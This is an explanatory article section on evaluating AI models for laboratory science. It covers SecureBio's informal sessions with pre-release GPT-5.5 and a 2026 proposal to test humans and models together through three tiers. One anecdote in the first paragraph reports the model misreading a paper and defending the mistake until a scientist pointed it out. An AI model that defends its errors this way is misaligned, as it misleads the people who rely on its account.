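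SecureBio made a similar but less formal comparison with GPT-5.5. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions. In one exchange, the model received a set of samples and a research aim, and proposed experiments that largely matched a study that hadn't yet been published. It also interpreted two of the study's figures correctly. In another exchange, it misread a paper and kept defending its mistake until the scientist pointed it out. These are anecdotes, and the scientists knew they were talking to a model. But planning a study is much closer to what an expert might want from a model than picking true statements from a list.

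### Testing people and models together

A more radical proposal is to stop treating people and models as competitors and measure how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues for this change, objecting that researchers usually consider a problem solved once a system beats a human baseline by itself.

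Their main reason is economic. They think benchmarks influence what developers build, so tests that reward beating people will lead to systems that replace workers instead of making them more productive. They also argue that such tests neglect abilities that matter in joint work, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that making a model as accurate as possible could make the human–AI team less effective, because people had more trouble predicting when the model would be wrong.

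Kulveit and colleagues cite tests of dangerous capabilities as good practice, because the concern there has always been what a person could do with a model. They think testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk. But in a biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices helped by models often scored lower than the best models did alone, so for them the model's own score overstated what the team could do. Experts might do better with a model than it does alone, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, but a trial with novices can't show that.

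Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing to limit costs. Ordinary benchmarks would remain as a fast, cheap screen. Developers would then test how the AI works with simulated users, and save real participants for systems close to release. The middle tier is the weakest for laboratory science. Kulveit and colleagues concede that simulated users probably show too little of real people's fatigue, bias and variety, and a simulated novice may not make the mistakes that a real one makes at the bench. In the third tier, some participants will be much better than others at working with AI, so testers would have to measure that skill to interpret the results.

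They suggest starting with software and testing four ways of fixing real faults in programs: a person alone, the AI alone, and two ways of working together. The same plan would suit a harmless chemistry task, such as finding out why a separation failed. Chemists would try some problems alone and others with a model, and the model would try them all by itself. Without the chemists' unaided score, nobody could tell how much the model had added. A developer who stopped collecting human scores once models had passed them would have to start collecting them again before running such a test.
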